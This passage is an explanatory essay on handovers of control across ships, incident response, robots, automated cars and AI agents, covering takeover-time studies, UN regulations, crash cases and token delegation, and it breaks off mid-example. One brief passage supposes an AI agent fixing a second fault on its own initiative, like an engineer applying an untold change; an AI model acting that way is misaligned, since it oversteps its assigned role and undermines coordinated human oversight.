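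Matching settings can't reveal every fault in the receiving station. In August 2023, the crew of the cargo ship BBC Africa tested the steering before departure and found no problem. As the ship was leaving the Houston Ship Channel, they transferred steering from one side of the bridge to the centre, and the rudder swung hard to the left, against the helmsman's actions. The chief officer repeatedly pressed the transfer button, without success. According to Insurance Journal's *NTSB* (2025), the captain regained control with an emergency override after about a minute, but the ship hit a moored vessel. A new holder should therefore test the controls while someone can still switch back. The Predator checklist also called for this, with a pilot in each seat during the change.

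An AI agent that takes over a task also needs to know its present state. For the billing repair, this includes which records the first subagent has changed, which refunds it has sent without hearing back from the bank, and any limits the engineer has set. The second subagent should check this information against the database before it changes anything, since the information may be wrong or out of date. Otherwise the second subagent could repeat a refund that the first had already sent, even if both agree on who has control.

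### Handing over command during a software failure

A pilot who hands over the controls often keeps command. When a large computer system fails, engineers may instead hand over command while the same person continues the repair. *Managing Incidents*, a chapter of Google's book on running reliable systems, describes an arrangement borrowed from the emergency services. An incident commander assigns roles and keeps track of the whole problem. Only the operations team changes the system, so a commander who has delegated that work does not type repair commands. Others handle communication and planning. The commander holds any role not yet delegated.

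The chapter illustrates this with two versions of an invented failure. In the bad version, an engineer called Mary is trying to repair a service as one datacentre after another stops working. A colleague, Malcolm, thinks of an improvement and applies it without telling her. The remaining servers restart with his change and then crash. In the good version, Mary asks another colleague, Sabrina, "Can you take command?" Sabrina agrees, gets a quick account of events so far and starts a shared record. Mary continues the repair, and the others tell her about anything they do.

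To pass command to someone in another location, the commander first explains the situation by phone or video. The old commander waits until the new person fully understands it before asking, "You're now the incident commander, okay?", and stays on the call until the new person firmly acknowledges. Everyone else working on the incident must then hear who is in command, because in a larger team someone who missed the change may keep taking orders from the old commander. Pilots' three-step exchange doesn't include this announcement, because in a small cockpit the two people involved are often the only ones who need to know.

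Google reports that planning and practising this approach shortened its average time to recover from failures, but it gives no figures, and practice alone might explain part of the gain. The rule that only one group changes the system seems well suited to AI agents. An agent that notices a second fault and fixes it on its own initiative would be doing what Malcolm did, even if the fix looked good in isolation.

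### Keeping the arrangement in view

An announcement helps only people who hear and remember it. Grubert, Dudley and colleagues (2026), in *Extended Reality as a Mediation Layer for Situated Human Control*, propose using extended reality to keep the current arrangement visible to teams of people and robots. Extended reality includes headsets that add computer graphics to the wearer's view of a room.

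One example is a robot that supports a patient's leg while a nurse changes a dressing. Doctors, trainees and relatives may be talking nearby, and the robot must not treat a teaching remark or something the patient says as an order. A display would show the care team who may currently command the robot, what that person's control covers, which actions are waiting for approval, and how to override the robot. It could also show whether the robot is acting by itself, waiting for permission or following a path that a person has adjusted.

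The display could also show divided rights. An experienced worker might hand one step of an assembly job to a trainee but keep the right to approve or interrupt it. A label showing only the trainee's name would hide that the experienced worker could still stop the robot.

Grubert and colleagues propose designs and a research agenda but do not test whether such displays prevent mistakes. They acknowledge that an ordinary screen can show who has control, and that extended reality is most useful where location matters, such as when showing which of several robot arms a person is directing. They also warn against putting too much information in the workspace.

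A visible display may not be enough. NTSB investigators who visited a ship equipped similarly to the destroyer McCain could see the displays of propeller speed and pitch from almost anywhere on the bridge. Yet on the McCain, Soule recounts, the throttles stayed mismatched for over a minute and nobody noticed. People could also miss a display of who has control if they had to remember to look at it, so a change of holder should also trigger a distinctive alert at both the station gaining control and the one losing it.

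## How long a driver needs to take over

When a Level 3 car prompts its driver to take over, the handover resembles one pilot offering control to another. But the driver may be reading, and the car may be nearing something it cannot handle. The prompt has to come early enough for the driver to respond, so the car's designers need to know how long people take to accept control. Drivers supervising a Level 2 car have a different task, because they often have to notice the problem themselves.

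### From the request to stable driving

Suppose a Level 3 car is driving along a motorway at 100 km/h when a crash blocks its lane. The takeover has five steps:

1. The car detects the crash, which is beyond what it can handle.
2. It issues a takeover request, usually a sound and a message, and keeps driving.
3. The driver looks up, puts the book down, moves hands and feet to the controls and works out what is happening.
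4. The driver makes a first deliberate input by steering or braking.
5. The driver steers round the crash and settles into stable driving.

The takeover time runs from the car's request to the driver's first deliberate input. The time budget runs from the request until the car would crash at its present speed. The takeover buffer is the time left in the budget after the first input, and the driver has to finish the manoeuvre within it. At 100 km/h, a 7-second budget means making the request 194 metres before the point of collision, so the range of the car's sensors limits the budget.

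Researchers usually measure takeover time in a driving simulator. The automation drives while participants read, watch a video or do a memory task, then asks them to take over at a moment they cannot predict. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, defines takeover time as ending when the driver turns the wheel by more than 2 degrees or presses the brake pedal by more than 10%. Some studies end it earlier, when the driver's hands return to the wheel. But people reach for the wheel largely by reflex, in about the same time whatever the situation, so this measure would miss the extra time they need to understand a difficult one.

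### Averages and slow drivers

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies that had a total of 4,556 participants. The studies reported 520 average takeover times for different groups and conditions, ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds. The slowest average came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, so they had no reason to hurry. Drivers who only had to brake at a bright red stop sign took 0.87 seconds on average.

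Drivers vary widely in how long they need to take over from an automated car. Eriksson and Stanton tested 26 drivers in a simulated car travelling at 70 mph in normal motorway traffic, with nothing urgent ahead. The drivers needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take control, according to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017). At that speed, a car covers about 800 metres in 25.7 seconds. Stanton wants designers to accommodate the full range of drivers, not just the average one.

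Only five of the 129 studies that Zhang and colleagues combined used a real car. Drivers may feel less danger in a simulator and respond more slowly. Four vehicle manufacturers reported 1,143 takeovers, with average times ranging from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. Liang and colleagues calculated an overall average of 1.14 seconds, less than half the average in Zhang's collection. The drivers and situations may also have differed, so the use of simulators may not explain the whole gap.

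Two features of the experiments tend to make takeover times look shorter than they would be on the road. Most experiments had the same people take over several times, and people respond about a second faster the second time. An owner who gets a first request after months of uneventful driving has had no such practice. Zhang and colleagues also point out that the reported averages leave out participants who never responded.

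### What slows drivers down

Many of the studies compared two conditions while keeping everything else the same. Zhang and colleagues averaged the differences:

| Condition | Average change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| A long time budget instead of a short one | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device such as a phone | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed before the request* | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic nearby* | +0.49 s |
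| A visual task that leaves the hands free | +0.29 s |
| Being able to anticipate the request* | −0.54 s |
| A request instead of no request | −0.58 s |
| A second takeover instead of a first | −1.00 s |
| A request by sound or vibration instead of a visual signal alone* | −1.41 s |

The asterisks mark results that rest on five or fewer studies.

Drivers holding a device are much slower to take over because moving their arms back to the wheel takes longer than noticing and understanding the request. Zhang and colleagues would forbid handheld devices wherever an urgent takeover is possible, and suggest mounted displays instead. They found no clear effect on takeover time from tasks that involved only listening or thinking.

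Drivers take over more slowly when they have more time, because they use it to check the mirrors or adjust their seat before they steer. Takeover time therefore reflects both how fast drivers can respond and how fast they think they need to.

This may also explain why Zhang and colleagues found no consistent effect of age. Older people react more slowly in laboratory tests, but they may drive more cautiously and take over promptly even when they could wait. Li and colleagues found that, after reading, older drivers averaged 4.33 seconds and younger ones 3.61, but Körber and colleagues found no significant difference between age groups.

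### Why a quick response can be a bad one

A driver may take over quickly only because the situation is urgent. In an experiment by Gold and colleagues, drivers given 7 seconds before reaching a hazard took over in 2.89 seconds on average, which left 4.1 seconds to deal with it. Drivers given 5 seconds took over in 2.10 seconds, which left only 2.9. Zhang and colleagues report that several studies that gave drivers little time found fast but dangerous responses, with severe braking or steering.

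Eriksson warns against applying time budgets from emergency experiments to ordinary handovers. A driver with only seven seconds to take over might swerve, change lanes suddenly or brake harshly. That may be acceptable to avoid a crash, but on an otherwise quiet road it creates a hazard for everyone else.

Measures of takeover quality can mislead too. Researchers often measure how close the car came to a collision by the time remaining before impact. A driver can score well by slamming on the brakes, which is uncomfortable and could surprise the driver behind. Liang and colleagues' review lists 38 indicators of takeover quality, and researchers have not agreed on a standard set.

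The same review concludes that budgets can also be too long. Drivers may mistake an early request for a false alarm and ignore it. The reviewers draw the relationship as an upside-down U, in which takeovers improve as the budget grows and then slowly get worse. They offer the curve as a hypothesis for others to test, and the evidence is stronger for the harm from short budgets than from long ones. Short budgets lead to abrupt manoeuvres and sometimes collisions. The reviewers expect long budgets to remain safe but to cause harm mainly through inefficiency, discomfort and lower alertness. In one study, older drivers preferred 45 seconds to 15. Most of the budgets recommended in the reviewed experiments are between 5 and 15 seconds.

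### How many drivers would be late

An average and a standard deviation can give a rough idea of how many drivers would need more time than a fixed budget allows. Li and colleagues' older readers had an average takeover time of 4.33 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.84. If their times follow a lognormal distribution, meaning that the logarithms of the times form a bell curve, most of them respond fairly quickly and a few take much longer. Individual takeover times usually have this long tail, but the lognormal shape is an assumption. Zhang and colleagues found that a lognormal curve fits the averages of different studies, although the times of individual drivers may not follow the same curve.

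The curve's two parameters are:

σ² = ln(1 + (1.84/4.33)²) = 0.166, so σ = 0.407

μ = ln(4.33) − σ²/2 = 1.383

With a time budget of T seconds, the share of drivers who have made no input by the end is:

P(late) = 1 − Φ((ln T − μ)/σ)

Here Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. For T = 7, that value is 1.38, and about 8% of the curve lies above it.

A driver who first touches the brake just as the budget ends is still at risk of a collision. In one study cited in the review, 4 seconds was the smallest buffer that kept collisions within the researchers' limit. The last column shows how many drivers would have a smaller buffer.

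| Time budget | No input in time | Less than 4 seconds left after the first input, or no input in time |
|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 29% | Nearly all |
| 7 s | 8% | 76% |
| 10 s | 1% | 16% |
| 15 s | Under 0.1% | 0.6% |

The estimated share of drivers who miss a long budget depends heavily on the assumed shape of the distribution of takeover times. With an ordinary bell curve of the same average and spread, only 0.1% of drivers would miss a 10-second budget, about a tenth as many. Accidents come from these rare slow responses, so Zhang and colleagues refuse to use averages to recommend a safe budget.

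The drivers in this example also faced no urgent danger. They might have responded faster with only 5 seconds available, so the 29% is probably too high for a real emergency. But the curve describes drivers who were awake and reading. A driver who has fallen asleep may not respond at all, and no curve fitted to alert drivers would account for that.

### Fitting the budget to the driver

Since drivers vary so much, some researchers want the car to vary the budget. It would predict how long this driver will take in the present situation, then add a buffer:

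time budget = predicted takeover time + takeover buffer

A driver absorbed in a book in heavy traffic would get an earlier request to take over than one watching an empty road. The car could predict how long the driver needs from the traffic, a camera that follows the driver's gaze, and sensors in the steering wheel and pedals. As with the earlier rules for choosing the moment of transfer, this depends on how well the machine can estimate the person's ability. The car also has to detect the problem well in advance. If another vehicle suddenly cuts in, there is no time to make the request earlier.

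In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) tried to find how much time drivers should be given to take over. In a simulator at Delft University of Technology, 57 people each took control from the car nine times on a two-lane motorway. They did a memory task until the car beeped three times and displayed "Please Take Over!", 7 seconds before it would have hit a crash scene. They then had to change lanes, pass the scene and return to their lane. After each takeover, they rated how it had gone and used a slider to show how much more or less time they would have liked.

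Nobody crashed, but most participants wanted more than 7 seconds to take over. Busier traffic made them less satisfied and more worried, and they braked and steered more sharply. By most measures, takeovers went best when drivers had 5 to 6 seconds left after their first input. From the participants' preferences, the researchers derived a rule that adds 6.35 seconds to predicted takeover times of up to 3 seconds and 5.30 seconds to longer ones. The resulting time budgets were closer to what participants had asked for than a fixed 7 seconds was, with a 13% lower mean absolute error and a 16% lower root-mean-square error, which gives more weight to large misses.

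This is weak evidence for adaptive budgets. Every driver had the same 7 seconds, so only those who responded within one second had 6 seconds left. The experiment cannot separate the benefit of a longer buffer from the advantage of being a driver who reacts quickly. It also cannot show that the benefit levels off at 5 to 6 seconds, because that was close to the longest buffer anyone could have.

The fixed 7-second budget was also a weak baseline, because participants had already shown that they wanted more time. A fixed budget of 9 seconds might have beaten it as well. Oddly, the adaptive rule gives 9.35 seconds to a driver predicted to need 3 seconds, but only 8.40 to one predicted to need 3.1. No participant drove with an adaptive budget, and Liang and colleagues say that testing this is a next step. Such a test should include a longer fixed budget, which would be much simpler to build and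 would not depend on the car's predictions.

### When nobody responds

Regulators have dealt with slow drivers by requiring the car to keep control until somebody takes over or the car has stopped. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets the conditions for approving automated lane-keeping systems, which steer and control speed for long periods on roads with no pedestrians or cyclists and with a physical barrier between opposing traffic. The regulation took effect in January 2021 with a speed limit of 60 km/h. Since January 2023 it has allowed up to 130 km/h, but only for systems that can change lanes by themselves to reach a safer stopping place.

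| Time since the request | What the car must do |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Give a visual signal and a sound or vibration, suspend films and other distractions on its own screens, and keep driving |
| 4 seconds at the latest | Escalate the warning and include one that the driver can feel |
| 10 seconds at the earliest | Begin a "minimum risk manoeuvre", with hazard lights on, that brings the car to a stop |
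| After stopping | Stay where it is, with hazard lights on, until somebody drives it manually |

In a severe failure, the car may begin the manoeuvre at once. Otherwise it should aim to brake no harder than 4 metres per second squared. The driver can still take over while the car slows down.

In the lognormal example, about 1% of the older readers had made no input after 10 seconds. If their car met the regulation, it would be braking with its hazard lights on by then, not heading uncontrolled towards the crash. Stopping has its own risks, particularly in a motorway lane, but it means that control has a default holder even if the driver does not wake up. Mercedes-Benz's road-going system also gives drivers 10 seconds (Liang et al., 2025).

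How much warning the driver gets depends on whether the problem is predictable. If it is, as with the end of the motorway, the car must ask the driver to take over early enough that it can still stop in time if nobody responds. At 130 km/h, driving for 10 seconds and then stopping at the target braking rate takes about 19 seconds and 520 metres, unless the car slows down sooner. If the problem is unexpected, such as roadworks or missing lane markings, the car must ask as soon as it detects the problem.

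When a collision is imminent, the car itself must brake as hard as necessary, and it may swerve if that is at least as safe. It may also delay giving up control until the danger has passed, or suppress driver input that would cause a collision. The regulation's introduction states that the driver can override the system "at any time", but these provisions allow exceptions in emergencies where a person might react too late or wrongly.

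The rules for accepting control resemble the pilots' exchange. If the driver simply takes hold of the wheel after a request, the car may hand over control only once it confirms that the driver is attentive, for example by checking that they are looking at the road or the mirrors. A driver holding the wheel can also take over by steering or by using the pedals to override the car.

The car must also check that the driver could respond to a request. It must treat the driver as unavailable unless at least two signs, such as blinking or deliberate head movements, have shown otherwise within the last 30 seconds. It warns an unavailable driver and must request a takeover if the warning continues for 15 seconds. At the slowest pace allowed, a driver who falls asleep would get a request after about 45 seconds, and the car could begin to stop 10 seconds later. The car must also request a takeover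 if the driver unbuckles the seat belt or leaves the seat for more than a second.

### The 2026 rules on automated driving

Regulation 157 covers only lane-keeping systems. In June 2026 the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted two broader sets of rules for automated driving, a UN Regulation and a Global Technical Regulation. The Global Technical Regulation takes effect through each country's own rulemaking, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

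The new rules focus on how manufacturers prove that a system is safe. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), a manufacturer must have an audited process for managing safety throughout the system's life, and must test the system in simulation, on a track and on real roads. The system must drive at least as well as a competent human. After the cars go on sale, the manufacturer must monitor and report on their performance, and each car must record safety-relevant data. UN News said in June that it expected the rules to take effect about a month later.

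Some of the limits in Regulation 157 may carry over to the new rules. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal to amend WP.29/2026/139* (2026), an entry in a database of vehicle rules, describes a May proposal to set a braking rate of 4 metres per second squared in the Global Technical Regulation, the same figure as in Regulation 157. The rate would apply in certain cases when the system falls back to a "mitigated risk condition". A separate proposal would exempt lane-keeping systems from Regulation 157 if they are already approved under the new UN Regulation, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 5 to the 01 series of amendments* (2026).

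The forum also amended about 90 existing regulations so that they can apply to automated vehicles, including those without a steering wheel or pedals. A passenger in a vehicle without these controls cannot take over the driving, however long the time budget, so the automation has to bring every journey to a safe end by itself.

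## Drivers who supervise while the car steers

Unlike a Level 3 car, a Level 2 car may reach its limits without alerting the driver to take over, because its software often fails to detect what it cannot handle. The driver must then spot the hazard, realise that the car won't deal with it, and act in whatever time is left. The driver has authority and responsibility for the whole journey, but the car controls the steering and speed for most of it. Flemisch and colleagues' limits imply that responsibility should not exceed ability, but a Level 2 driver's ability can drop without the driver noticing.

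### Takeovers without a request

Takeover experiments usually measure time from the car's request that the driver take over. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, studied ordinary journeys, where there was often no request, so they measured from the moment the assistance system switched off. They collected 16,446 switch-offs from 364 drivers in 99 models of car, mostly in North America. Each clip covers the ten seconds before and after the switch-off, and combines video of the road with data on speed, pedals and steering. The recordings come from cars running openpilot, a driver-assistance program that owners can install themselves. In about two-thirds of the clips, openpilot only recorded while the manufacturer's own system drove.

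The researchers excluded takeovers in which the driver was about to turn, change lanes or stop at a traffic light, which left 6,206. In 65.6% of the remaining takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver began before the system disengaged. In these cases, the driver and the system were briefly both acting on the car while its log still showed the system as engaged.

The overlap between the driver's action and the system's control is usually very short. The median driver acted 0.08 seconds before disengagement, and braking commonly switches the system off, so most overlaps are probably the delay between the driver's command and the car's response rather than a struggle for control. But anyone relying on the log alone would date the takeover slightly too late and attribute the start of the driver's braking to the car.

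The danger often grew after the driver took control. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system disengaged. In 78.5% of these cases, the minimum time to collision (the gap between the two vehicles divided by the closing speed) was lower in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. Where drivers braked, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after disengagement.

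This doesn't mean that the drivers braked badly. Let s be the gap, c the closing speed and b the amount by which the driver's braking exceeds that of the vehicle ahead. Wang and Zhou give the rate at which time to collision (TTC) changes:

d(TTC)/dt = −1 + s × b / c²

Time to collision starts to rise only when b exceeds c²/s. Suppose the gap s is 30 metres, the closing speed c is 5 metres per second and the deceleration b is 0.6 metres per second squared. The driver will avoid the collision with about 9 metres to spare, but the time to collision will first fall from 6.0 to 5.5 seconds over almost three seconds before rising.

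The recordings also cannot show whether the car would have done better or worse if it had kept control. Drivers tend to step in when a situation is already getting worse, so it is likely to get somewhat worse whoever is driving. The order of events also does not establish whether the driver or the system caused each disengagement. In a smaller sample of 308 disengagements, drivers braked first in 209, but 12 had no recorded pedal or steering input. In those 12, the driver may have pressed a cancel button, or the system may have switched itself off. People who install openpilot and share their recordings may also differ from other drivers.

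Wang and Zhou studied what prompted drivers to take over by fitting a model to how they braked afterwards, then applying it to the seconds before the takeover. Drivers were more likely to take over when the car was closing on the vehicle ahead faster than it would have under the model. Adding this comparison improved predictions of takeovers only slightly, from 0.756 to 0.765 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In a separate review of dangerous takeovers, 323 involved rapid closing. In 97 of those, the vehicle ahead was visible on video but missing, late or wrong in the car's own data, so a driver who waited for a warning might never have received one.

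### Watching a machine that rarely fails

A driver can step in early only if they are watching. Evidence that people watch poorly for rare events predates the 1951 report Pritchett cited. In 1948 the British psychologist Norman Mackworth reported an experiment in which people watched a pointer move round a clock face for occasional double jumps. They missed more of the jumps after the first half hour. Automation adds another difficulty, which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983 as an irony. As a machine becomes more reliable, its supervisor gets less practice at taking over and has less reason to stay ready for a failure.

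Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, tested this with 106 Volvo employees, none of whom worked on automated driving. Each spent about half an hour on a test track in a car that steered itself and followed another car at up to 70 km/h. The car ahead then swerved to reveal an obstacle about three seconds away, either a bag of rubbish or a stationary inflatable car.

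In the first of three experiments, the researchers asked 30 people to supervise but gave them no reminders. More than a third looked away from the road for over eight seconds at a time, and the longest glance away lasted 39.6 seconds. One person was asleep when the obstacle appeared. The car braked by itself in this experiment, so nobody crashed.

Reminders largely solved the problem of drivers looking away. In the second experiment, a message appeared when a driver looked away for too long, and no glance away lasted more than eight seconds. In the third, half of the drivers also received reminders to keep their hands on the wheel. But in these two experiments the car neither braked nor gave a warning, and 21 of the 76 drivers hit the obstacle.

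| Preparation | Reminders | Obstacle | Drivers who hit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-page manual | Eyes on the road | Bag | 5 of 16 |
| Classroom training | Eyes on the road | Bag | 4 of 15 |
| Classroom training | Eyes on the road | Imitation car | 3 of 15 |
| Classroom training | Eyes on the road and hands on the wheel | Bag | 4 of 15 |
| Classroom training | Eyes on the road and hands on the wheel | Imitation car | 5 of 15 |

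The half-hour classroom training included a warning that the car would not detect objects on the road and a risk scenario in which the driver has to brake or steer around one. Sixteen of the 60 people who received the training still crashed.

### Seeing the obstacle and expecting the car to act

The drivers who crashed were looking at the obstacle. In *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) reviewed videos of the same 76 drivers and found that all but one kept their eyes on the road throughout the last two seconds. About half of those who crashed never steered, and none of them braked. The others who crashed steered too late.

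The drivers who crashed seem to have been waiting for the car to act. When Victor and colleagues interviewed them after the drive, 95% said they had expected it to. One had been about to steer but held back because "I thought the car would steer away from the bag". A driver who is watching the road can see a bag in the lane, but must also conclude that the car is going to hit it before acting. The car had dealt with everything in its path for half an hour, so waiting a moment longer seemed reasonable, but drivers had only three seconds to act and often waited too long.

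All 21 drivers who crashed were among the 46 who reported high trust in the car's ability to handle the obstacle, and none of the 26 with low trust crashed. High-trust drivers typically began to steer 1.1 seconds before reaching the obstacle, and low-trust drivers 1.9 seconds before. But the drivers rated their trust after the event, when they already knew whether they had crashed, so Pipkorn and colleagues report an association and do not claim that trust caused the crashes.

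The third experiment provides only weak evidence on whether requiring drivers to hold the wheel affects crashes. Nine of the 30 drivers with this requirement crashed, compared with 7 of the 30 without it. With groups this small, the true effect could be anything from about 16 percentage points fewer crashes to 29 points more. Pipkorn and colleagues note that hands on the wheel may help in other emergencies, such as when the car suddenly steers the wrong way. The experiment does show that holding the wheel is not enough to prevent a crash, since seven of the nine drivers who crashed under the requirement already had their hands on the wheel 15 seconds before the collision.

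The 28% crash rate is not a reliable forecast for public roads. The drivers were on a test track with researchers in the back seat, and some may have guessed that hitting a bag or a balloon would do no harm. Two of the five who hit the bag in the second experiment said they had decided not to intervene. The study also had no comparison group driving manually, so it cannot show how many drivers would have hit the obstacle without automation.

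In the simulator study *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, drivers made their first relevant manoeuvre in response to a developing hazard significantly later with hands-off Level 2 automation than when they drove manually, and they came closer to a collision. The researchers found only one significant difference in how soon drivers first looked at a hazard, and they suspected it was due to chance. This fits the test track results, where drivers saw the problem but were slow to take responsibility for it.

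### What driver monitoring can detect

Driver monitoring systems try to keep drivers ready by checking their eyes with a camera, their hands with a sensor that detects force on the steering wheel, or both. Neither check measures what the driver expects the car to do. Several drivers in Victor's third experiment would have passed both checks until they hit the obstacle.

Monitoring drivers can also cause badly timed handovers. *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* quotes drivers whose cars switched off the automation because the driver had not been paying attention. One said that after some beeping "it'll kick you out". This penalty may teach drivers to be more careful, but it gives them control just after the system has detected that they aren't ready for it. By contrast, a Level 3 car approved under UN Regulation No. 157 must normally confirm that the driver is attentive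 before it hands over control.

Some drivers also switched the automation off by accident while trying to prove that they were holding the wheel. A light push on the wheel counts as evidence of attention, but a slightly harder one counts as a command for the automation to give up control. A driver who pushes too hard may not realise at first that the car has stopped steering, which creates the control deficit that Flemisch and colleagues warned about. A camera that monitors the driver's gaze avoids this confusion because looking at the road has no effect on the steering.

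Another design reverses the roles, so that the person drives and the machine monitors. De Winter and others tested this in a driving simulator experiment with 91 people. Some of them drove manually while an eye tracker monitored them, and the automation took control only when they were distracted. In one version the car did not announce when this backup was active, so that drivers would be less tempted to rely on it. People are better at driving than at supervising, but this design gives up the convenience that makes drivers want Level 2 automation.

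Pipkorn and colleagues expect an early prompt to make drivers respond sooner, because drivers would start judging for themselves how fast the obstacle was approaching. A prompt can help only if the car detects the obstacle in time.

### Seconds before a barrier in Anhui

On the night of 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 electric car crashed into a concrete barrier at roadworks on a motorway near Tongling, in the Chinese province of Anhui, killing three students. It had been travelling at about 116 km/h under Navigate on Autopilot, Xiaomi's Level 2 system. SHINE, a Shanghai news site, published the timeline that Xiaomi drew from the car's data:

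| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 22:27:17 | The driver-assistance system is active |
| 22:28:17 | It issues a mild distraction alert |
| 22:36:48 | It asks the driver to hold the steering wheel |
| 22:44:24 | It warns of an obstacle ahead and begins to slow the car |
| 22:44:25 | The driver takes control, steers left and presses the brake pedal to 31% |
| 22:44:26 | The driver steers slightly right and presses the brake to 38% |
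| 22:44:26–28 | The car hits the barrier |

The driver in the Xiaomi crash responded to the warning within about a second, faster than the averages in most simulator studies of takeovers. The impact came two to four seconds after the warning, at about 97 km/h. TechNode's *Five key facts about a dramatic Xiaomi EV crash that kills three* (2025) contrasts this interval with Chinese government guidelines that suggested giving drivers at least ten seconds after a warning to take back control. At 116 km/h, a car covers more than 320 metres in ten seconds.

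The timestamps do not show whether harder braking would have stopped the car. A driver who reacts in one second and then brakes at 8 metres per second squared, which is close to the limit on a dry road, needs about 97 metres to stop from that speed. The car covered roughly 60 to 120 metres between the warning and the impact. Harder braking would at least have reduced the force of the crash.

The car's automatic emergency braking did not help. Gizmochina's *Fatal Xiaomi SU7 crash kills three* (2025) reports Xiaomi's explanation that it could not detect that kind of barrier. Another system had detected an obstacle and begun to slow the car, but the emergency braking, which could have braked much harder, was not designed to respond. A driver could easily assume that a car that warns of a barrier would also make an emergency stop for it.

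Reports differ on how control passed from the car to the driver. According to AFP (2025), Xiaomi said that the car issued a warning and "handed control to the driver", which suggests that the car ended its own control. Fortune (2025) reported that the driver retook the wheel, which suggests that the driver intervened while the car was still slowing down. The published log fits Fortune's account better. Under either account, the log shows the driver in control at impact, although the car had driven into the situation. The whole timeline comes from Xiaomi, which had an interest in how people read it.

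TechNode notes that the driver could be held liable, because every driver-assistance system then available in China was Level 2 or lower and required constant attention. The earlier alerts would support that view, but they do not show that an attentive driver would have had enough time.

### Whom the law treats as the driver

A Florida jury divided responsibility for a similar failure. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo using Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a junction at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring Dillon Angulo.

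Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame, noting that he had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's control of its speed. According to *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash* (Stempel, 2025), McGee admitted that he had not been driving safely but also testified that he had expected Autopilot to avoid the collision. The judge cited this testimony when she let the case go to trial. Most of the drivers who crashed on Volvo's test track had also expected their car to avoid the collision.

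According to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, the judge held that a jury could find Autopilot defective because drivers could activate it on roads it was not designed for, including the one where McGee crashed. In its *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida also considered expert opinions that the driver monitoring was defective and that Tesla failed to warn and train drivers.

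In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Tesla has to pay more than $42 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the judge refused to set the verdict aside. Tesla appealed, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists the case as pending. In a brief of 9 July, the Chamber, a business lobby, objected that the verdict would create a duty to fit cars with features not standard in the industry. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also want the appeals court to overturn the verdict or at least cut the punitive damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*.

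McGee was the driver throughout, and the jury held Tesla responsible as the maker of the product he was using, not as a second driver. This avoids the "moral crumple zone" that Elish described. It also means a company can be partly responsible for a crash even though the driver had full legal authority over the car.

UN Regulation No. 171, in force since September 2024, sets the conditions for approving Level 2 systems in countries that apply the UN's vehicle regulations, a group that excludes the United States and China. The driver remains responsible for driving at all times. The system must check that the driver is engaged, escalate its warnings if not, and stop the car if the driver still does not respond. Manufacturers may not mislead customers about what the system can do. That rule addresses false expectations more directly than monitoring does, but the drivers in Victor's study formed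 their expectations mainly by riding in a car that worked well.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates a new legal role, the "user-in-charge", for a person who sits where they could take control of an authorised self-driving car but is not controlling it while the self-driving feature is on. The user-in-charge generally commits no offence through the way the car drives. A company, the "authorised self-driving entity", answers to the regulator for the car's driving. The user must still be fit to drive and respond to a request to take over, and becomes responsible for the driving again when the time allowed to respond runs out. In 2025 the government said it planned to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

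Under the Act, a car counts as self-driving only if nobody needs to monitor it or its surroundings to be ready to intervene immediately, so a Level 2 car cannot qualify. McGee and the driver of the Xiaomi would therefore both have been ordinary drivers under British law.

| Rule | Who counts as the driver | What the company answers for |
|---|---|---|
| Benavides verdict, under appeal | The person at the wheel | A defective product |
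| UN Regulation No. 171 | The person at the wheel | Meeting the approval conditions, including driver monitoring |
| UK Act, Level 2 car | The person at the wheel | Not marketing the car as self-driving |
| UK Act, authorised car driving itself | Nobody in the car; the person at the wheel is the user-in-charge | The way the car drives |

The British test is whether the car needs a supervisor, not how much of the steering it does. If a Level 2 system improved until it needed help only once a year, the person at the wheel would still be the driver but would have even less reason to expect to intervene.

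## Keeping a record of who authorised and who is acting

After a car crash, investigators can usually find out who sat at the wheel and whether the automation was on, but a company may know less about a change to its own database. If the engineer in the billing case gives the coding agent their password, the database lists the engineer as the author of every correction, including those the engineer never saw. The company could instead keep two entries for each action, one for the party whose authority the action relies on and one for the party carrying it out.

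### One name or two

Many online services use OAuth, a standard that lets a program act for a person by presenting a token instead of the person's password. A token is a piece of data, usually signed, that sets out what its holder may do. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines how a program swaps one token for another when it passes a request to the next system.

The new token can work in two ways. With impersonation, it names only the engineer, and the database cannot tell the agent from the engineer. With delegation, the agent keeps its own identity and the token names both parties. A simplified delegation token for the subagent that corrects the billing records would look like this:

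```
{
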